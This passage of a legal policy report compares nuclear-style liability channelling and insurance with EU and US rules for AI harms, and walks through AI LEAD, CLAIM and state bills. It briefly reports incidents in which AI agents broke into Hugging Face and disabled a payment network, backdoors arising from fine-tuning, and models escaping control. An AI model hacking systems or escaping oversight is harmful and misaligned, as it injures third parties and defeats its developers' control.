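| Proof of fault | Not needed after an "extraordinary" accident | Not needed |
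| Limit | $16.3 billion | Well above what the developer could pay |
| Who insures it | One insurers' pool, then all reactor owners | Probably an insurers' pool, or a mutual insurer that the developers own |
| Losses beyond that | Congress decides | Government reinsurance or indemnity |

Trout thinks developers can generally prevent harm more cheaply than users, especially as models become more autonomous. A user may see only the result of an AI agent's work, whereas the developer can test how the agent behaves. Making the developer alone liable would also give insurers a clearer risk to price and fewer lawsuits to pay for.

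Compulsory insurance would address both the judgment-proof problem and what economists call the winner's curse. The developers most likely to succeed may be those that most underestimate the danger, because they spend less on caution and release their models sooner. Such a company ignores a disaster it does not expect, but it would still have to pay this year's insurance premium.

Trout also expects insurers to make AI safer. Since catastrophes are too rare to provide useful statistics, insurers would have to study how a system could fail and inspect it. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactors, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and gives their recommendations to the owners. A pool can also pay for safety research without the risk that a competitor will use it. Insuring AI this way would avoid some of the weaknesses of cyber insurance.

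Reactor owners also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. Trout cites a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute passed them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The liability system is probably only part of the reason for this oversight, because the owners also feared that another accident would destroy public trust in all of them or bring stricter regulation.

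In a companion paper, Trout proposes that the government indemnify developers for disasters that private insurers could not cover, and charge them according to the risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers. Tran also considers several layers of public and private cover, but warns that companies and insurers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

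### What channelling would change in the AI supply chain

If the hospital's sixty deaths counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, the families could collect their $600 million from the developer without proving fault. They would not have to compare the fine-tuner's testing with the pharmacist's check, and it would not matter that the fine-tuner had only $10 million. They would still have to show that wrong doses caused the deaths.

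But the fine-tuner and the hospital would owe the families nothing. In the earlier example, a $4 million test saved the fine-tuner $9 million in expected liability under negligence law. If the developer bore all the liability, the test would save the fine-tuner nothing, so the fine-tuner would skip it unless the developer or a regulator required it.

A nuclear operator has the same problem with its suppliers, and *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* asks whether the law should continue to protect the architects and engineers who design plants. But the operator is well placed to check their work because, as the World Nuclear Association notes, it usually takes part in building the plant for four or five years. Trout's proposal moves liability from the company that runs the technology to the company that makes its central component. An AI developer finishes its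 model before most customers start work, and it may have thousands of customers, many beyond its accountability horizon.

One remedy would be to let the developer recover money from a customer that removed safeguards or ignored clear instructions, as India's 2010 law let operators recover from suppliers. The companies would still argue about fault, but only after the victims had been paid. This would give the hospital group, which can pay $150 million, a reason to be careful. The start-up would have much less reason because it has only $10 million, so small companies that adapt models for dangerous uses might also need compulsory insurance.

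Channelling would have worked well for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI would have been liable without any inquiry into JFrog's software or Modal's customer. It would have been less fair in the British incident, where Anthropic would have paid for harm that AISI also helped cause.

Lawyers would argue about whether either incident "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. The nuclear commission's decision on Three Mile Island suggests that a vague definition may exclude even a very serious accident. But a precise threshold encourages companies to stay just below it. American reactors under 100 megawatts do not contribute to the second layer of cover. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a plant with six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors would need no more than $74 million of insurance under the current rules, although its total capacity would be 462 megawatts. A law that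 covered only AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power could have the same weakness.

### Whether a cap is a subsidy

A liability cap is a subsidy if the company could otherwise have paid more. Economists disagree about the size of the nuclear subsidy because nobody knows the chance of a very large accident. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

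Trout argues that a cap on liability need not weaken deterrence, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. A cap well above the developer's wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the developer pay for more of the risk it creates than it does now. Trout doubts that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful.

In the example from Weil's proposal, a developer that can pay at most $100 billion has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so its own expected loss is $10 million. If it had to insure itself up to Trout's $200 billion cap, the expected claims would be $20 million, and a premium that reflected the risk would double its financial incentive to be careful. This would be better than relying on bankruptcy to limit its liability, but the public would still bear 98 percent of the $1 billion expected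 harm. The cap would, however, subsidize a developer that could pay more than $200 billion.

No private market could supply anything like $200 billion of cover for one developer. If AI insurers offered the $500 million available for a nuclear site, an industry pool would have to provide the other $199.5 billion. Five leading developers sharing that equally would each owe about $40 billion, compared with $158 million for a reactor. Anthropic could pay that from its $131 billion in cash, but perhaps not if a second accident followed or the first drove away its customers and investors. A smaller pool is more realistic, though careful developers would still pay for a competitor's mistake.

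### Models that leave the developer's servers

Nuclear liability depends on licensed plants at fixed locations. A regulator knows who operates each reactor, an insurer can inspect it, and the operator can shut it down. *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges the criticism that AI lacks the centralized control and clear physical limits of nuclear weapons, and replies that it is comparing AI to civilian nuclear power. This only partly answers the criticism, because nuclear power plants have those features too.

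A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers is similar enough to a plant operator for much of the nuclear liability system to work. An insurer could inspect the developer's tests and monitoring, and the developer could suspend a dangerous customer. If someone stole the model, the developer might reasonably remain liable, since it was responsible for keeping the model secure.

Open weights do not fit this arrangement, because the developer can't inspect the copies or turn them off. If the developer were liable for every later use, it would pay for harm caused by strangers' changes, and might decide never to publish a model. If liability moved to whoever modified the model, that person would often be anonymous or unable to compensate victims. Channelling would make matters worse if it protected someone who deliberately removed the safeguards, so an AI law would need at least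 the nuclear conventions' exception for people who cause damage on purpose.

The conventions also give jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the accident happened. That country is usually easy to identify for a reactor, but an AI accident might involve a Chinese model, an American who modified it, a server in Ireland and victims in India. A country could require developers to buy insurance before releasing a model's weights there, but the insurer would have to cover copies it could not inspect, anywhere in the world, for as long as anyone used them.

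## What European law now requires of each company in the chain

Under European Union law, a person injured by a defective product, including AI, may claim the whole loss from any company that made the product or a defective part of it. Nuclear law, by contrast, makes one company liable for an accident. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes strict liability and replaces a law from 1985. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that, after a correction to the text, the directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The EU's AI Act is a separate safety law that regulators enforce and that gives victims no damages.

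### One patient's claim

Suppose a German hospital buys a new dosing system in 2027 from a European start-up that built it by fine-tuning an American developer's model. The system recommends a double dose for a patient with kidney disease, and the resulting injury costs the patient €1 million in care and lost earnings.

The start-up is the easiest company to sue. Under the directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The start-up might argue that a recommended dose is only information, which the directive does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted this kind of argument from the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument should be weaker for the start-up,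 because the new directive names AI systems as products and this one is built to calculate doses.

The patient can also sue the model developer, because the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A component can be intangible, so a base model almost certainly qualifies. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the start-up's design or instructions. American law protects component makers similarly, but European law puts the burden of proof on the developer.

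Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. If safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A hospital that retrained the dosing system on its own records could therefore become liable as a manufacturer. It would avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed, but that is hard to prove for a neural network, because retraining can alter its behavior in cases very different from the new data.

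Under the directive, a modification counts as within a developer's control if the developer authorizes or consents to it. The developer cannot escape liability for a defect by showing that such a modification introduced it after the sale, so a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service might have to pay for defects its customers create. A manufacturer does not consent to someone connecting another product merely by making this technically possible. Courts will have to decide whether similar reasoning protects a developer that publishes its model's weights.

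A hospital that only uses the system is not liable under the directive, but the patient can still sue the hospital for negligence under German law. Even if the hospital skipped the pharmacist's check, the start-up and the developer owe the patient the same amount.

### How the patient would prove it

The patient has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant companies to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. It can also make them compile what they know into a document a non-expert can follow. The court has to protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read the document.

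Several presumptions then help the patient, although the companies may rebut each one.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| A company failed to disclose the evidence it had to | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
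| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for AI because the European Parliament and Council gave machine learning as an example of complex technology. A patient does not have to explain how a model works to show that proof is too difficult. In the German case, a record of repeated double doses for kidney patients might be enough.

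If the law required a product to keep logs and it could not, the court presumes a defect. That gives companies a reason to keep records, but only where another law requires them. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the EU has postponed that duty. The disclosure rule covers only the parties to the case, so a patient who has not sued the cloud company must rely on national law to get its records.

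### Who pays, and what contracts can still do

Suppose 60 patients each lose €1 million and the start-up has €10 million. If the base model was defective, liability is joint and several, so the patients can collect all €60 million from the developer. If the start-up alone is liable, they receive about €167,000 each. The directive does not require companies to carry insurance. It lets countries set up a fund for victims whose defendants are insolvent, preferably without using public money.

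A patient may be able to sue in Europe instead of America. The importer of a foreign product is also liable, as is a representative whom the manufacturer has appointed in the EU to carry out specified tasks. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. If courts decide that this representative also counts as one under the directive, as the wording suggests, the patient would have a European defendant, though it might not have enough money to pay the damages.

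No contract can limit the patients' claims, so a consumer term that caps damages at $100 would not affect them. Contracts between the companies remain valid, and a developer that pays the patients can still demand reimbursement from the start-up. The directive specifically allows small software makers to negotiate a waiver of reimbursement with a larger company that builds their software into its product.

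The new directive also stops countries from capping a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from the same defect. The 1985 law allowed such caps, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. Under that cap, 10,000 people injured by a defective model would have received at most €8,500 each on average. Removing the cap helps victims of a catastrophe as long as the manufacturer has more than €85 million. No EU country can now adopt a nuclear-style cap for these claims by itself.

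### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It excludes property and data used for work, with some allowance for property used for both work and private purposes. It does not cover purely economic loss, so the 100,000 shops that lost income when an AI agent disabled a payment network would get nothing under it. Hugging Face would also get nothing, because it is a company. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither marketed nor put into service, which could exclude many accidents during testing.

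The directive does not cover open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity. A university that publishes a model this way is therefore not liable under it, but a start-up that builds the model into a paid product is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product. Free software can still be commercial, for example if it is supplied in exchange for users' personal data. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services will probably face a dispute over whether the release was commercial.

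A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew. A fine-tuner whose harmless-looking data sets combined into a backdoor might have used this defense successfully before researchers described the effect in November 2026. The defense would be harder for a company that can still update its system, because the defect must have remained undiscoverable for as long as the product was within the company's control.

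Countries may continue to exclude the defense that a defect was unknowable wherever their existing laws already do so, and may exclude it for other particular categories of products if they can justify it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defense, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. A Finnish patient could therefore win a case about an unknowable defect that a German patient would lose.

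### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had drafts, and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany's Bundestag has since passed a new product liability law, as the governing coalition announced in October in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it takes effect on December 9. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). As of December 4, Austria's government had not yet put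 a bill before parliament, Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. Judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, and a victim might be able to sue the government for being late. Even in countries that have adopted the directive, the old law still governs products marketed before December 9. It was never clear whether that law covered software, so people harmed by a model released before that date may have a weaker claim than those harmed by a later one.

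### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims alongside the new product rules. The directive would have covered claims by individuals or companies against manufacturers or users of AI, for any type of loss that national law compensates.

The proposal contained two presumptions. If a company refused a court order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. The second presumption concerned causation. Suppose the dosing system sends orders straight to the pharmacy and the hospital has ignored the instructions for monitoring it. The patient would have had to prove the hospital's fault and show that the wrong dose caused the injury. The court would then have presumed that the fault influenced the dose,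 provided this was reasonably likely. The proposal would not have helped the patient if the system had only advised a doctor who then made the decision.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

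The European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages," and asked for a law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar idea for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which have yet to take effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has also said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

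The charger is a poor example for van Sparrentak's case, because the new product directive already makes an AI manufacturer liable for that kind of injury. Testing is a better example, because Hugging Face could not use the product directive. It could sue for negligence, but the rules would vary from country to country. Kokalari's reply is stronger on prevention than on compensation, since fines under the AI Act go to public funds rather than to victims. Reviving the 2022 proposal would only partly solve these problems. Claimants would still have to prove fault in most cases, and the proposal's presumption about causation would have done little to help Hugging Face, because the logs already recorded what had happened.

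### What developers must tell the companies that build on their models

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that plan to build on them, even if those companies don't request it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation should cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. It is meant to let the recipient understand what the model can and cannot do, so a developer that knew its model made mistakes with kidney patients would find it hard to justify omitting those mistakes.

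Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide this documentation if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and do not charge for the model. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

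The information mostly flows down the chain. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a hospital will have to report serious incidents to the start-up that supplied its system, but the Act does not clearly require the start-up to tell the model developer. The developer might never learn that its model fails in the same way at several hospitals.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, in a package of amendments on which Kokalari led the Parliament's work.

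| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| August 2, 2027 | Developers of models marketed before August 2025 must comply |
| December 2, 2027 | Main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | The same for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

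The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Jahangir that the Commission had asked developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, for details of their safety practices.

### When a fine-tuner becomes responsible for a model

A company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission uses computing power as a guide. It treats the company as a provider, the Act's word for a developer, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

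A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters that trained on 25 trillion tokens took about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ calculations,

so the threshold for modifying it is 10²⁵. If the start-up fine-tunes the model once on 100,000 patient records of 1,000 tokens each, it uses

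6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations.

The start-up would need more than 83,000 times as much compute to cross the threshold. Freshfields reports that if the start-up could not find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold would be a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The start-up would be far below both thresholds.

Even a company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

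The Commission wants to spare the many people who make small changes to existing models, and computing power is easy to measure. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. GPT-4o became hostile after a small fine-tuning run on insecure code. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle act against a small modification that removed a model's safeguards. However, its FAQ describes the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and a fine-tuner would reasonably rely on that.

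The start-up still has duties as the provider of a dosing system, however much computing power it used. The Act also treats anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use as the provider of a high-risk system, so a hospital that turned an ordinary chatbot into a dosing tool could acquire those duties without any fine-tuning. The threshold should not affect damages either, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that they do not apply to liability law. A fine-tuner far below the one-third threshold can therefore still be a manufacturer under the product directive.

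### Which of the five mechanisms the package stops

Using contracts to defeat a victim's claim is the only way of avoiding liability that European law fully blocks, and it does so only for the injuries and losses that the product directive covers. The law also does much to help those victims when they cannot trace the cause, because courts can order disclosure of evidence and presume a defect or a causal link. The main gap is that companies can escape liability for defects that science could not have revealed.

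Information still fails to pass between companies in the chain, though less often than before. Developers have to inform the companies that build on their models, but those companies have little duty to report back. The open-source exemption also removes the developer's duty to inform for many smaller models.

When a defendant cannot pay, the directive helps victims if a richer company made a defective component. If the defect came only from a start-up's own work, the victims are no better off, because the start-up does not have to buy insurance.

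Diluted incentives may be the problem that has improved least. Under the directive, a company can be liable even if it was careful, so companies that split damages equally might still skip precautions that were worth their cost. A country could avoid this by dividing damages according to fault, because the directive leaves reimbursement between companies to national law.

### Where compute providers stand

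The AI Act uses computing power to decide which developers have extra duties but gives no comparable duties to the companies that supply that power. Even the duty to protect the physical infrastructure of a systemic-risk model falls on the model's developer. A supplier of services for a high-risk system will have to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. This duty might cover some cloud companies, but it would not require them to check who is training a dangerous model.

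The product directive comes closer to including cloud companies. It treats a digital service as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and gives the traffic data in a navigation system as an example. A dosing system that runs on rented servers cannot work without them, so hosting seems to fit the definition. The directive excludes internet access, however, and cloud companies will probably argue that they are no different from internet providers.

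Even if the patient won that argument about hosting, they would still have to show that the hosting service itself was defective to hold the cloud company liable for a wrong dose. It might, for example, have mixed up two patients' records. A company that supplied only the computing power for training is even less likely to be liable, since its service was never part of the finished product.

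## American proposals to impose, limit or shield liability

The United States has no federal counterpart to the European product liability directive. Americans harmed by AI rely mainly on state tort law, and legislators disagree about whether to extend that law, protect companies from it, or create duties that officials enforce. As of early December 2026, none of the federal bills and drafts below appears to have become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

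The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that developers should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Existing law may not make them liable. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Few precedents settle whether the developer or the user pays, or how careful a developer has to be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

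A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), that courts might struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability to unpredictable machines. The law leaves that problem largely unsolved, because a company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

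### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a much broader bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, careless failure to warn, broken promises about the product, or a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. In a claim over a dangerous defect, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. Developers could not avoid liability by blaming misuse that was foreseeable.

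The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviors as part of a system's design. This could help the patients harmed by the backdoor that arose from harmless-looking data. They would lose a claim for failure to warn if nobody could have foreseen the danger, but they might still win a claim for a dangerous defect. European law would usually excuse a defect that nobody could have discovered.

The bill also counts financial injury as harm, whereas under ordinary tort law the shops that lost income when an AI agent disabled a payment network would usually recover nothing. However, the bill is inconsistent about whether businesses can sue. It defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, but its section on lawsuits mentions only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. A shopkeeper who personally owns a business could probably sue, but an incorporated shop or a company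 such as Hugging Face might not be able to.

The bill also divides liability between developers and deployers in an unusual way. A deployer would be liable under the bill if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A hospital that neglected to have pharmacists check the doses would have done neither, so the families would have to sue it for negligence under state law.

An exception applies if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer can then be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. Suppose the start-up's work alone caused the sixty deaths, and the families lost $600 million. The start-up has $10 million and the hospital group has $150 million, so the families could collect $150 million instead of $10 million. The hospital group could seek reimbursement from the start-up, but would recover little. Hospitals would therefore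 have good reason to check a supplier's finances and insurance before buying. None of the other American proposals discussed here is known to address judgment-proof companies this directly.

The bill would also make some contract terms unenforceable. A developer could not unreasonably limit its liability in a contract with a deployer, so the clause capping the start-up's liability at a year's fees might not be enforceable. A court would have to decide whether the prohibition also covers an indemnity that makes the hospital bear the start-up's losses, which is less clear because such a clause shifts liability without exactly limiting it.

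The wording on shared fault is confusing. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." Joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole loss. If courts gave more weight to "portion," liability would be only several, meaning each company would owe just its own share, which is worse for victims when one company cannot pay.

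### Bills aimed at hacking agents

After the break-in at Hugging Face, some legislators proposed narrower laws about agents. On September 30, 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, put forward a bill that would cover companies that operate agents as well as developers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

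Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable under this bill if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is close to a negligence standard. Under that standard, OpenAI would have had to justify switching off its safeguards during the test in the July incident. The criminal penalties could also influence managers of a company too poor to pay damages, which is one reason Shavell included them among the remedies for judgment-proof defendants.

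A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (announcement carried by Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

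Weil, who has long argued for strict liability, told reporters that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody might be liable under current law. The CLAIM Act would address that gap better than the Hawley-Murphy bill. A careful developer might meet any standard of reasonable limits and still release an agent that unexpectedly broke into a payment network. The victims would then recover nothing under the Hawley-Murphy bill.

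### Strict liability bills for the states

States could adopt strict liability without waiting for Congress. The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill in July that would make developers of the most capable AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Developers of such models in the same supply chain would be jointly and severally liable. A company could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

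In a summary, the Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about training and safety is inside a few laboratories. This is a good reason to change the burden of proof, but not necessarily to impose strict liability. American courts can already order companies to hand over documents, and legislators could presume fault when a company has not kept adequate records. Strict liability would also compensate victims when the records show that everyone was careful.

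The Future of Life Institute's separate product liability bill would also cover smaller accidents. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model. According to the institute's summary, the alteration must also have been unforeseeable. Any developer, distributor or deployer could have to pay the full loss, which they would then divide among themselves according to their contributions. The bill would void contracts that shift a developer's liability to other businesses, including indemnities that the AI LEAD Act may leave in force.

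Florida's attorney general wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring when chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The payments to victims would set it apart from most laws that governments enforce, because fines normally go to the state.

### Duties that governments enforce

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. Neither law lets victims sue for a violation, but victims can still sue under ordinary tort law.

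*House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill with much larger penalties. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act in an emergency.

| Text | Status | Largest penalty | What would add up to $1 billion |
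|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 1,000 violations |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 334 violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act, federal | Introduced in July 2026 | $20 million a day | 50 days |

The state penalties are too small to make a developer take an expensive precaution. A developer that broke a promise to run the $4 million test from the earlier example would owe at most $1 million under SB 53, if the state counted one violation. It could also avoid the penalty by promising less in its plan. But the state can collect a fine, unlike damages, before anyone is injured and without proving that the violation caused harm. The reports also give other companies, insurers and victims information they would otherwise lack.

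Trahan's earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, would extend such duties to the whole country. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents, and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). The government could seek civil penalties and court orders. A commission of House Democrats declined to support the draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026)).

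Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different law, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but had published no text by mid-September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a dangerous model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

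In tort law, victims can sue over a breach of a duty of care, but the phrase may mean something else in the pact US senators are considering. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a power for the commerce secretary to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. Unless victims also get an explicit right to sue, a developer could breach this duty and owe them nothing under the new law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework for catastrophic risks on the same day as the CLAIM Act draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

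Anthropic has also given lawmakers a draft bill. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, says the government could ask a judge to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

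Developers could pay their own evaluators, as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. Anthropic's draft forbids making the payment depend on the result, but an evaluator might still hope to be hired again. The requirement that a risk be imminent is a larger weakness. A model that could help with an attack might not count as an imminent risk until someone had begun to plan one, and by then the developer might already have published the model's weights.

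PYMNTS reports that a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until it met criteria set by a federal program. This would prevent more accidents than an order issued after deployment if officials chose good criteria, but it would also delay models that turned out to be safe.

### Immunity and federal override

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over an AI system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, used the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and update information about how the model works and where it fails. The protection would not cover fraud or reckless conduct.

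In the hospital case, the families might lose their claim against the model developer, the only defendant that could pay $600 million. The hospital group and the start-up could pay $160 million between them, and the start-up might be immune too. The exchange makes more sense when the professional can realistically catch the mistake. Hurried pharmacists often cannot, though a doctor who reads one recommendation can.

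Some legislators might want to extend this exchange to catastrophes, so that a developer who published safety reports would owe victims nothing unless it had been reckless. That would be much harder to defend. The reports would show outsiders some dangers, but once the developer had published them, further precautions would not reduce its liability. The victims of an anonymous attacker might also have nobody else to sue, whereas the patients of a careless hospital can at least sue the hospital.

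A narrower kind of protection could help information move between companies. The Great American AI Act would extend existing protection for companies that share information about cyber threats, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In Diekmann's game, five companies could each give a warning that costs a quarter of what it saves each of them, and the chance that nobody gives it is 18 percent. If less legal risk cut the cost to a tenth, the formula would give

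0.1^(5/4) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percent. Protecting a warning is therefore different from protecting a dangerous product.

Federal law could also limit liability by overriding state law. The Great American AI Act would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the act would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models." Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everyone, but a state law making model developers strictly liable might not.

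The Senate leaders' draft would also override state AI laws, and Anthropic's would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluations. It would be odd for Congress to rely on lawsuits for safety, as Bessent recommends, while overriding the states' efforts to make those lawsuits effective.

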